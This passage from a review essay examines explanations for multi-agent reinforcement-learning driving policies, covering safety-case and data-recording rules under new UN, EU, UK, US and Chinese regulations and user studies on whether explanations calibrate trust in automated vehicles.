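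Most of these questions are about planning, which includes anticipating what other road users will do. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues find that research on explanations has concentrated on perception (what the car detected) and control (how it steered or braked), with few in-depth studies of planning. An explanation of perception could show that A detected B, but not why A predicted that B would keep slowing down.

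### Duties to show that a car is safe

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the drafts, explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national law.

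The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

Both texts require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers do this mainly through a safety case, a set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority reviews. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and on-road monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

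For the merge, a manufacturer might claim that A joins motorways as safely as a careful driver. It could argue that A accelerates only when the gap is already long enough or when A can still stop if B doesn't yield. The evidence could come from simulations, test tracks and public roads.

Suppose A completes $n$ independent simulated merges without a dangerous one. If the true probability of a dangerous merge is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 0.05 gives an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, of about

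$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 safe simulated merges, the true rate of dangerous merges could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or ten a day for a fleet that merges 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that simulated drivers behave like real ones. If they yield too readily, running more simulations won't correct the estimate.

A readable policy or a causal explanation could strengthen such a case by showing that A checks whether it can still stop. But a manufacturer could also rely on test results without explaining any individual merge.

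*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the EU's own rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Its introductory text on EUR-Lex calls for a safety management system, criteria for judging whether the safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, and reports on vehicles in use.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act also requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For the merge, a company would therefore have to consider both whether A left enough room under the rules of the road and whether it avoided a crash.

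The United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), a UN official said the country had endorsed the new global text. That endorsement doesn't make the text US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the federal road safety agency, says each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text. If a country decides it can't, it must explain why to the UN forum in writing.

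China has gone further by publishing a mandatory national standard for cars that drive themselves in some or most conditions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

### Duties to record what happened

Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", a case devised by the International Telecommunication Union. A girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses. Investigators depend on what the car recorded about its surroundings, the traffic signs and the road rules it acted on.

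The new UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving. The UN forum had already endorsed guidance on such systems in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). Under recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the system should log the time of events such as switching the automation on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or falling back to a safer mode. When triggered by an event such as a collision, it should also store a continuous stream of data on the car's motion and sensors.

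TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes work for the UK transport department on what vehicle data to store. Time-stamped records help reconstruct an incident and establish who was in control, which is much of what an insurer wants to know.

The vehicles' records may not be enough to answer the investigator's questions. If only a collision triggers detailed recording, the merge could leave little more than a few log entries, because A and B never touched. Triggering it on hard braking as well would solve this problem. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental think tank, recommends mandatory reporting of incident data and suggests that near-miss data may also be relevant.

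An investigator also needs to know how closely the cars' clocks agree. Suppose A's record shows that it braked at 3.2 seconds past the minute and B's shows 3.5 seconds. If the two clocks could differ by half a second, the investigator can't tell which car braked first, or therefore which one was reacting to the other. Boggess and colleagues' diagrams for robots without a shared clock wouldn't show the order either.

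Even perfect recordings of speeds and positions don't show why a network made a decision. They can help engineers find out later if the company keeps the exact inputs to A's network, the contents of its memory at that moment, and the version of the software that was running. Engineers could then rerun the decision with B's speed changed. A video of the road would not be enough, because another network would have to estimate what A's sensors detected.

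Manufacturers must also report events on the road to authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists reporting "critical and significant occurrences" as a separate duty from data storage. In the United States, an NHTSA order first issued in 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In such a report, the company tells the agency that A braked and what followed, but it needn't explain how A's network reached the decision.

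### Is there a duty to explain a decision?

Of the UN rules, the duty to report serious events comes closest to requiring an explanation, since an authority that learns of a crash will probably ask what caused it. But published summaries of the rules mention no duty to explain why a network chose a particular action. Governments are still discussing the matter. According to a status update summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan collected views on end-to-end systems, in which a learned model handles everything from sensor input to driving. Governments and companies generally thought that Regulation No. 185 could apply to these systems without special treatment. They also considered explainability and root-cause analysis important, and Japan proposed further work on explainability as a basis for finding causes and correcting faults.

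The International Transport Forum goes further, recommending that developers design AI systems to explain how specific decisions follow from specific inputs. Such an explanation would help when a vehicle misreads a road sign, but it would miss part of why A merged, because A learned in training to rely on drivers who yield, and that reliance isn't an input. The report also quotes an international standard that defines explainability more broadly, as expressing the "important factors" behind a system's results in a way people can understand. A's training partners could count as one of these factors.

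European data protection law may offer another route. Omeiza and colleagues point out that the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of decisions based on their personal data. They argue that autonomous vehicles shouldn't be exempt, because tracking a car can reveal where its passengers go and when. That is a good reason to explain how a company uses location data, but a weak basis for demanding to know why A braked, because A was responding to the speed and position of other cars, which had little to do with anyone's personal data.

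The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly leaves cars to vehicle law. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight, don't apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules for those vehicles. The Act's right to an explanation of certain individual decisions covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not a car's decision to brake.

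The UK's Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame. They might well want to know why A accelerated, but even with a copy of A's network, they would have to run experiments to find out.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, comes closer to what the passenger wants. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for groups such as users, the public and accident investigators. At the lower levels, users receive documentation or training. At level 3, they can ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. These match the "why" and "what if" questions that Omeiza and colleagues list. However, a fluent explanation may not faithfully describe how the system made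 its decision.

GlobalAutoRegs describes a US NHTSA paper from October 2026 that lists potential chapters on automated driving, including the safety case, communication between people and the vehicle, and the capture and reporting of data. None of the chapters is specifically about explaining decisions.

Without a legal duty, operators decide how much to reveal. Omeiza found in 2022 that displays in automated cars sometimes showed the surroundings and the planned path but did not answer "why", "why not" or "what if" questions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes crash statistics and describes how it builds its safety case. This helps people judge how the fleet performs but does not explain why a particular car braked. The British company Wayve has presented research models that generate descriptions of their driving in words. An investigator would need to check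 these descriptions against what the driving model responded to before relying on them.

### Do cars on the road use MARL?

MARL for driving still appears to be mainly a research tool. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, review its use for driving in convoys, changing lanes and crossing junctions without traffic lights. They describe its deployment in real connected vehicles as "still in its early stages". The obstacles include unreliable communication between vehicles, roads shared with human drivers, and differences between simulators and real traffic.

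Zhang and colleagues give a more basic reason in their survey of MARL for driving. Reinforcement learning has to try out actions whose results it can't predict, and mistakes with real vehicles are expensive. Developers therefore usually rely on simulators and recorded driving instead of putting these policies straight onto real robots.

The two surveys describe the field up to 2024, so a company may have put such a policy on the road since then. A company's use of reinforcement learning also doesn't show that it used MARL, since it may have trained one car among simulated drivers that didn't learn. To establish that a car runs a MARL policy, the developer would have to disclose that several agents learned together and that all or part of the resulting policy controls the car.

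MARL could also affect the approval of a car, even one controlled by a hand-written planner. A developer might use jointly trained agents as the surrounding traffic in a simulator, as SMARTS allows, and submit the results in a safety case. If those agents had learned to make room for one another, the tested car could seem safer at merges than it would be among human drivers. The authority reviewing the case would therefore need to know how the simulated drivers had learned to behave.

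## Do explanations help people to understand and rightly trust these vehicles?

Researchers have tested explanations on drivers and passengers, mostly in simulators, and have measured at least four outcomes. An explanation can improve one outcome without improving another. For example, a person can like an explanation without learning anything from it, or trust a car more without knowing when it is likely to fail.

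| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the explanation | Was the reason for merging clear? |
| Stated trust | Questionnaires, or a choice between relying on the car and taking control | Would you let A merge? |
| Correct prediction | Questions with a right answer about what the system will do or what it prefers | Will A wait if B holds its speed? |
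| Calibrated trust | Trust in a reliable system compared with trust in an unreliable one | Do you rely on A less when other drivers seldom yield? |

Some studies collect several of these measures separately. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* used a quiz and trust ratings, so Omeiza could compare what people understood with how they felt. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 206 people chose what to do in a driving scenario, such as taking over from the car, and then rated their confidence, comfort and trust.

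In their survey of explanations for driving, Omeiza and colleagues describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Someone who overtrusts a car may use it in conditions it cannot handle, while someone who distrusts it may not use it at all. A test of calibration therefore needs a system that sometimes fails. One simple measure is

$$C = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{safe}) - P(\text{rely} \mid \text{unsafe})$$

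Suppose A would handle 80 of 100 merges safely, and a supervisor can leave each one to A or take over. Without explanations, the supervisor relies on A in 60 per cent of the safe merges and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones, so $C = 0$. A reassuring explanation raises both figures to 90 per cent. Trust rises, but $C$ stays at 0, and 18 unsafe merges go ahead instead of 12. A more informative explanation raises reliance to 90 per cent in the safe merges but lowers it to 20 per cent in the unsafe ones, so $C = 0.7$ and only 4 unsafe merges go ahead. Overall reliance is 76 per cent with the informative explanation and 90 per cent with the reassuring one, so the reassuring explanation would score higher in a study that measured only reliance.

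### Saying what the car does, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator for *Why did my car just do that?*, an early experiment that many later papers cite. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and the last heard nothing.

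Students who heard only what the car was doing strayed over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only what the car was doing made drivers feel that it was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Drivers who heard a reason also rated the car higher on an index of adjectives such as "helpful" and "reliable".

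Only one of the six safety measures, straying off the road, showed a significant difference, so it may be a chance result. The paper also reports that hearing both messages made drivers anxious, but this finding is hard to rely on because the printed scores contradict the description of the scale. Better steering also wouldn't help a passenger in a car that drives itself.

In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) simulated a car that did all the driving. Their 32 participants experienced four versions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, one afterwards, and one that let them approve or reject the action first. Participants trusted the car more, and liked it more, when the explanation came before the action. Their anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

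An explanation given after the event may still help people to understand. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers heard the reason for a takeover request after the car had made it. The drivers felt they understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more. That may have been sensible, since a takeover request shows that there is something the car can't handle.

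It is sometimes better for a car to stay silent. In *When2Talk* (2026), 41 people aged 19 to 30 gave their reasons for wanting a car to speak immediately, later or not at all. These included how serious the event was, what the passenger was doing and whether the information would still be useful later. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) cites a study of collision avoidance in which longer spoken messages overloaded drivers and cancelled out the safety benefit of a highly reliable system.

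### Good driving with a wrong explanation

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly and lawfully. Each participant watched nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The first explanation gave the correct action and reason, and the second gave the correct action but named a cyclist as the reason. The third got both wrong, describing the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

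| Rating after each video | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All these differences were highly significant. Satisfaction fell when the explanation was wrong, and so did confidence in the driving, even though the driving was identical in all three versions. Confidence fell further when acting on the mistaken description would have caused a crash.

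Judged by the videos alone, participants were wrong to lose confidence. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the errors had no connection with how the car drove. But a passenger who hears "cyclist" when a pedestrian is crossing can't tell whether the mistake lies in the speech software or in the system that steers. An error is a warning about the driving if the explanation comes from the driving policy, whereas it may mean very little if a separate program writes the explanation.

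Every version of the experiment included an explanation, so it can't show that accurate explanations made people trust the car more than no explanation would have. It also used mistakes that viewers could see for themselves. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. If A merged because it misjudged B's intentions, a passenger who heard "the other car is making room" would have little chance of noticing the error in time.

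### Does more detail make passengers anxious?

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Oxford studied the same problem in *A transparency paradox?* (2025), using a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each of the 39 participants took three rides of about four minutes. The spoken explanations on one ride were vague, with every cyclist, van or motorbike called a "vehicle" and every pedestrian a "road user". The explanations on the other two rides were detailed enough to expose mistakes in recognising objects. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one of these rides, and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The mistakes never affected the driving.

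The preprint, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gives the average ratings on seven-point scales:

| | Vague | Detailed, few errors | Detailed, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on the other two. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings, but the explanations made them feel obliged to keep checking the car's decisions.

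According to the preprint's abstract, vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but average feelings of safety were practically the same for the vague ride and the ride with few errors. The journal version claims only that vagueness did not make passengers feel safer.

These findings don't justify hiding a car's errors from passengers, because the errors in the simulator were harmless by design. On a real road, a car that misidentified half of what it mentioned would give its passengers good reason to worry. Vague explanations would sound the same whether the car recognised objects well or badly, so they can't help passengers tell a good system from a poor one. The researchers recommend explanations that adapt to what each stakeholder needs to know.

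### Does trust follow reliability?

The car always drove well in these two experiments, so neither could show whether an explanation persuades people to trust a car that drives badly. Taylor and colleagues came closer to testing this by varying the accuracy of the car's spoken information. Thirty people sat in a simulated car that sometimes asked them to take over. The information was always accurate for half of them and accurate 67 per cent of the time for the others. One voice assistant gave the reason for an event immediately, while another gave it only on request.

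Drivers with accurate information took over faster with both assistants. They also complied with more takeover requests, but only when the assistant waited to be asked for reasons. So their behaviour depended to some extent on reliability, which is better evidence of calibrated trust than questionnaire answers. However, every driver had some form of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations caused this.

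Earlier work cited by Taylor and colleagues suggests that transparency can lead people to trust unreliable systems too much. In a 1996 target-recognition task, people performed best when a reliable automated assistant gave them detailed information and worst when an unreliable one did, apparently because they had become complacent. Other studies found that greater transparency softened the loss of trust that low reliability normally causes, which is overtrust if the system really is unreliable. But the evidence is mixed, since another study found that transparency reduced the harm that low reliability does to performance.

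Explanations that reveal a system's limits seem more promising. The Oxford researchers describe an experiment in which an animated heartbeat showed the car's uncertainty and helped its operators calibrate their trust. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report a study in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when a car clearly showed its limitations. In Greydanus and colleagues' experiment with Atari agents, saliency maps helped more students pick the sounder of two agents. This is one of the few results in which explaining learned policies helped people tell a good one from a flawed one.

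Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies of AI systems in general and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), though results varied widely between studies. Squaring that correlation suggests that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies used questionnaires, so the average mostly reflects stated trust. It can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, and it may not apply to cars.

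### Explaining a trained driving policy

People in the driving experiments above mostly heard messages that researchers had written or edited. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, computed explanations from trained policies instead. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway, each with different rewards for staying in the right-hand lane, driving fast and changing lanes. After watching four scenes with an agent, participants had to work out which of two rewards it valued more.

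One kind of explanation, called COViz, is a video of two possible futures. The program makes it as follows:

1. At each step of a simulated drive, it identifies the agent's preferred action and its second choice.
2. It forces the agent to take the second choice, then lets the policy drive on for seven steps.
3. It returns to the same moment and continues with the preferred action.
4. It selects moments for which the two futures end in situations of very different value:

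$$I(s) = |V(s_{\text{chosen}}) - V(s_{\text{alternative}})|$$

In the video, a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone if it had taken the second choice.

The other kind of explanation is a bar chart that splits the agent's Q-value into parts, one for each reward:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{lane}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{speed}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{change}}(s,a)$$

Suppose the parts are 5, 1 and 2 for moving right, and 2, 3 and 2 for staying in lane. The totals are 8 and 7, so the agent moves right, and the bars show that it is giving up some speed to be in the right-hand lane.

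Amitai and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited online. In the first, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw the video, the bars and the combination. Participants rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Satisfaction, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
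| Scenes only | 31% | 5.40 | Not tested |
| Two futures | 42% | 4.90 | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 5.29 | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone. Neither satisfaction nor confidence differed significantly between the groups, though satisfaction was highest in the group with the fewest correct answers. In the second study, 57 per cent ranked the video first, although it had produced the fewest correct answers, and 53 per cent ranked the combination last. A company that chose its display by customer preference would probably choose one that leads to fewer correct answers.

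Even a score of 64 per cent means that more than a third of the answers were wrong. The paper describes the video and the bars as better than random guessing, but if each question had only two possible answers, guessing would score 50 per cent, and only the combination of the two scored higher. The questions were also about which rewards an agent preferred, so someone could answer them all correctly and still not know whether the car would merge in front of them.

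In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) recorded how long people took to understand explanations and how they rated them. Their tool, PolicyExplainer, fits a decision tree to a trained agent's choices and shows the features that led to an action. It can answer "why", "why not" and "when" questions. Ten computer science students who were not experts in reinforcement learning compared it with written explanations from an older method for an agent driving a taxi around a grid.

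All ten students rated PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding, mental effort and increased trust. The written explanations did much worse, and some participants gave up on them. But the students decided for themselves when they had understood, and nobody asked them to predict what the taxi would do. The explanations also came from a surrogate, so even a clear explanation could have misrepresented the agent.

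An explanation should sometimes reduce trust. In another of the study's examples, a robot that can carry two boxes has learned to carry only one at a time, so someone who understands this should trust it less to work efficiently. Mishra and colleagues also interviewed three HIV researchers about an agent that recommends drugs. The researchers found the tool easy to use, and two said that its questions made them consider alternatives. Although they were experts in the agent's subject, the interviews did not test whether they could spot a bad recommendation.

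### How far do these results apply to MARL?

None of these driving experiments explained cars that had learned together:

| Study | People tested | Source of the explanations | Was the explained system sometimes unreliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 students | Scripted messages | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 people, average age 24 | Scripted messages | Only the explanations |
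| Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 39 people, including students and university staff | A separate program, edited by the researchers | Only object recognition |
| Taylor and colleagues | 30 drivers | Scripted messages | Only the spoken information |
| Amitai and colleagues | 115 and 49 online participants | The trained policy | No |
| Mishra and colleagues | 10 students, 3 HIV researchers | A tree fitted to the trained policy | Not varied |

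Scripted messages are useful for testing how people react to a certain kind of explanation, because the researchers can control every word. They can't show whether a program could extract a true explanation from a policy network. Amitai and colleagues addressed that problem, though with only one learning agent on their highway. Its reward bars might show that it favors the right-hand lane, but not that car A merges because it has learned to rely on car B.

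Boggess and colleagues' experiments used teams of robots in grid worlds, not vehicles. CEMA's user study involved traffic, but a planner drove the car.

None of the experiments in the table recruited regulators, accident investigators or engineers who maintain automated cars. Students' reactions are a poor guide to what these people would do with an explanation. A suitable experiment would give investigators recordings of crashes with known faults and measure how often they found the fault with and without an explanation, and how sure they were when wrong.

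None of these experiments compared implicit with post-hoc explanation of the same multi-agent driving task. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, suggest that intrinsic explanations may help passengers during the trip, while post-hoc ones are useful for investigating accidents. In practice, these uses can overlap. If a decision tree was steering, an investigator would want to see it, and a program could compute a post-hoc explanation quickly enough to show it to a passenger.

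The highway study comes closest to comparing implicit and post-hoc explanations, although it is not presented as such a comparison. The reward bars need a network with separate outputs for each reward, which developers have to build in before training. The video of two futures needs only a finished policy, a ranking of its actions and values, and a simulator. People did not do significantly better with one than with the other, and they did best with both, though the study covered only one learning car and one kind of question.

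To test whether explanations help people calibrate their trust in a MARL policy, researchers could place the same car A among two groups of drivers. One group would yield 95 per cent of the time, as B did in training, and the other 70 per cent. If A accelerated every time, near-collisions would occur in 5 per cent of merges in the first group and 30 per cent in the second. Participants would read an explanation of each merge and decide whether to let A attempt the next one. "The gap is opening" would sound equally reassuring in both groups, but "A is relying on the other car to keep slowing down" would give participants a reason to trust A less among the drivers who yield less often. Researchers could run the test once with a decision tree controlling A and once with a network and post-hoc explanations, then compare how much less often participants let A merge among those drivers.
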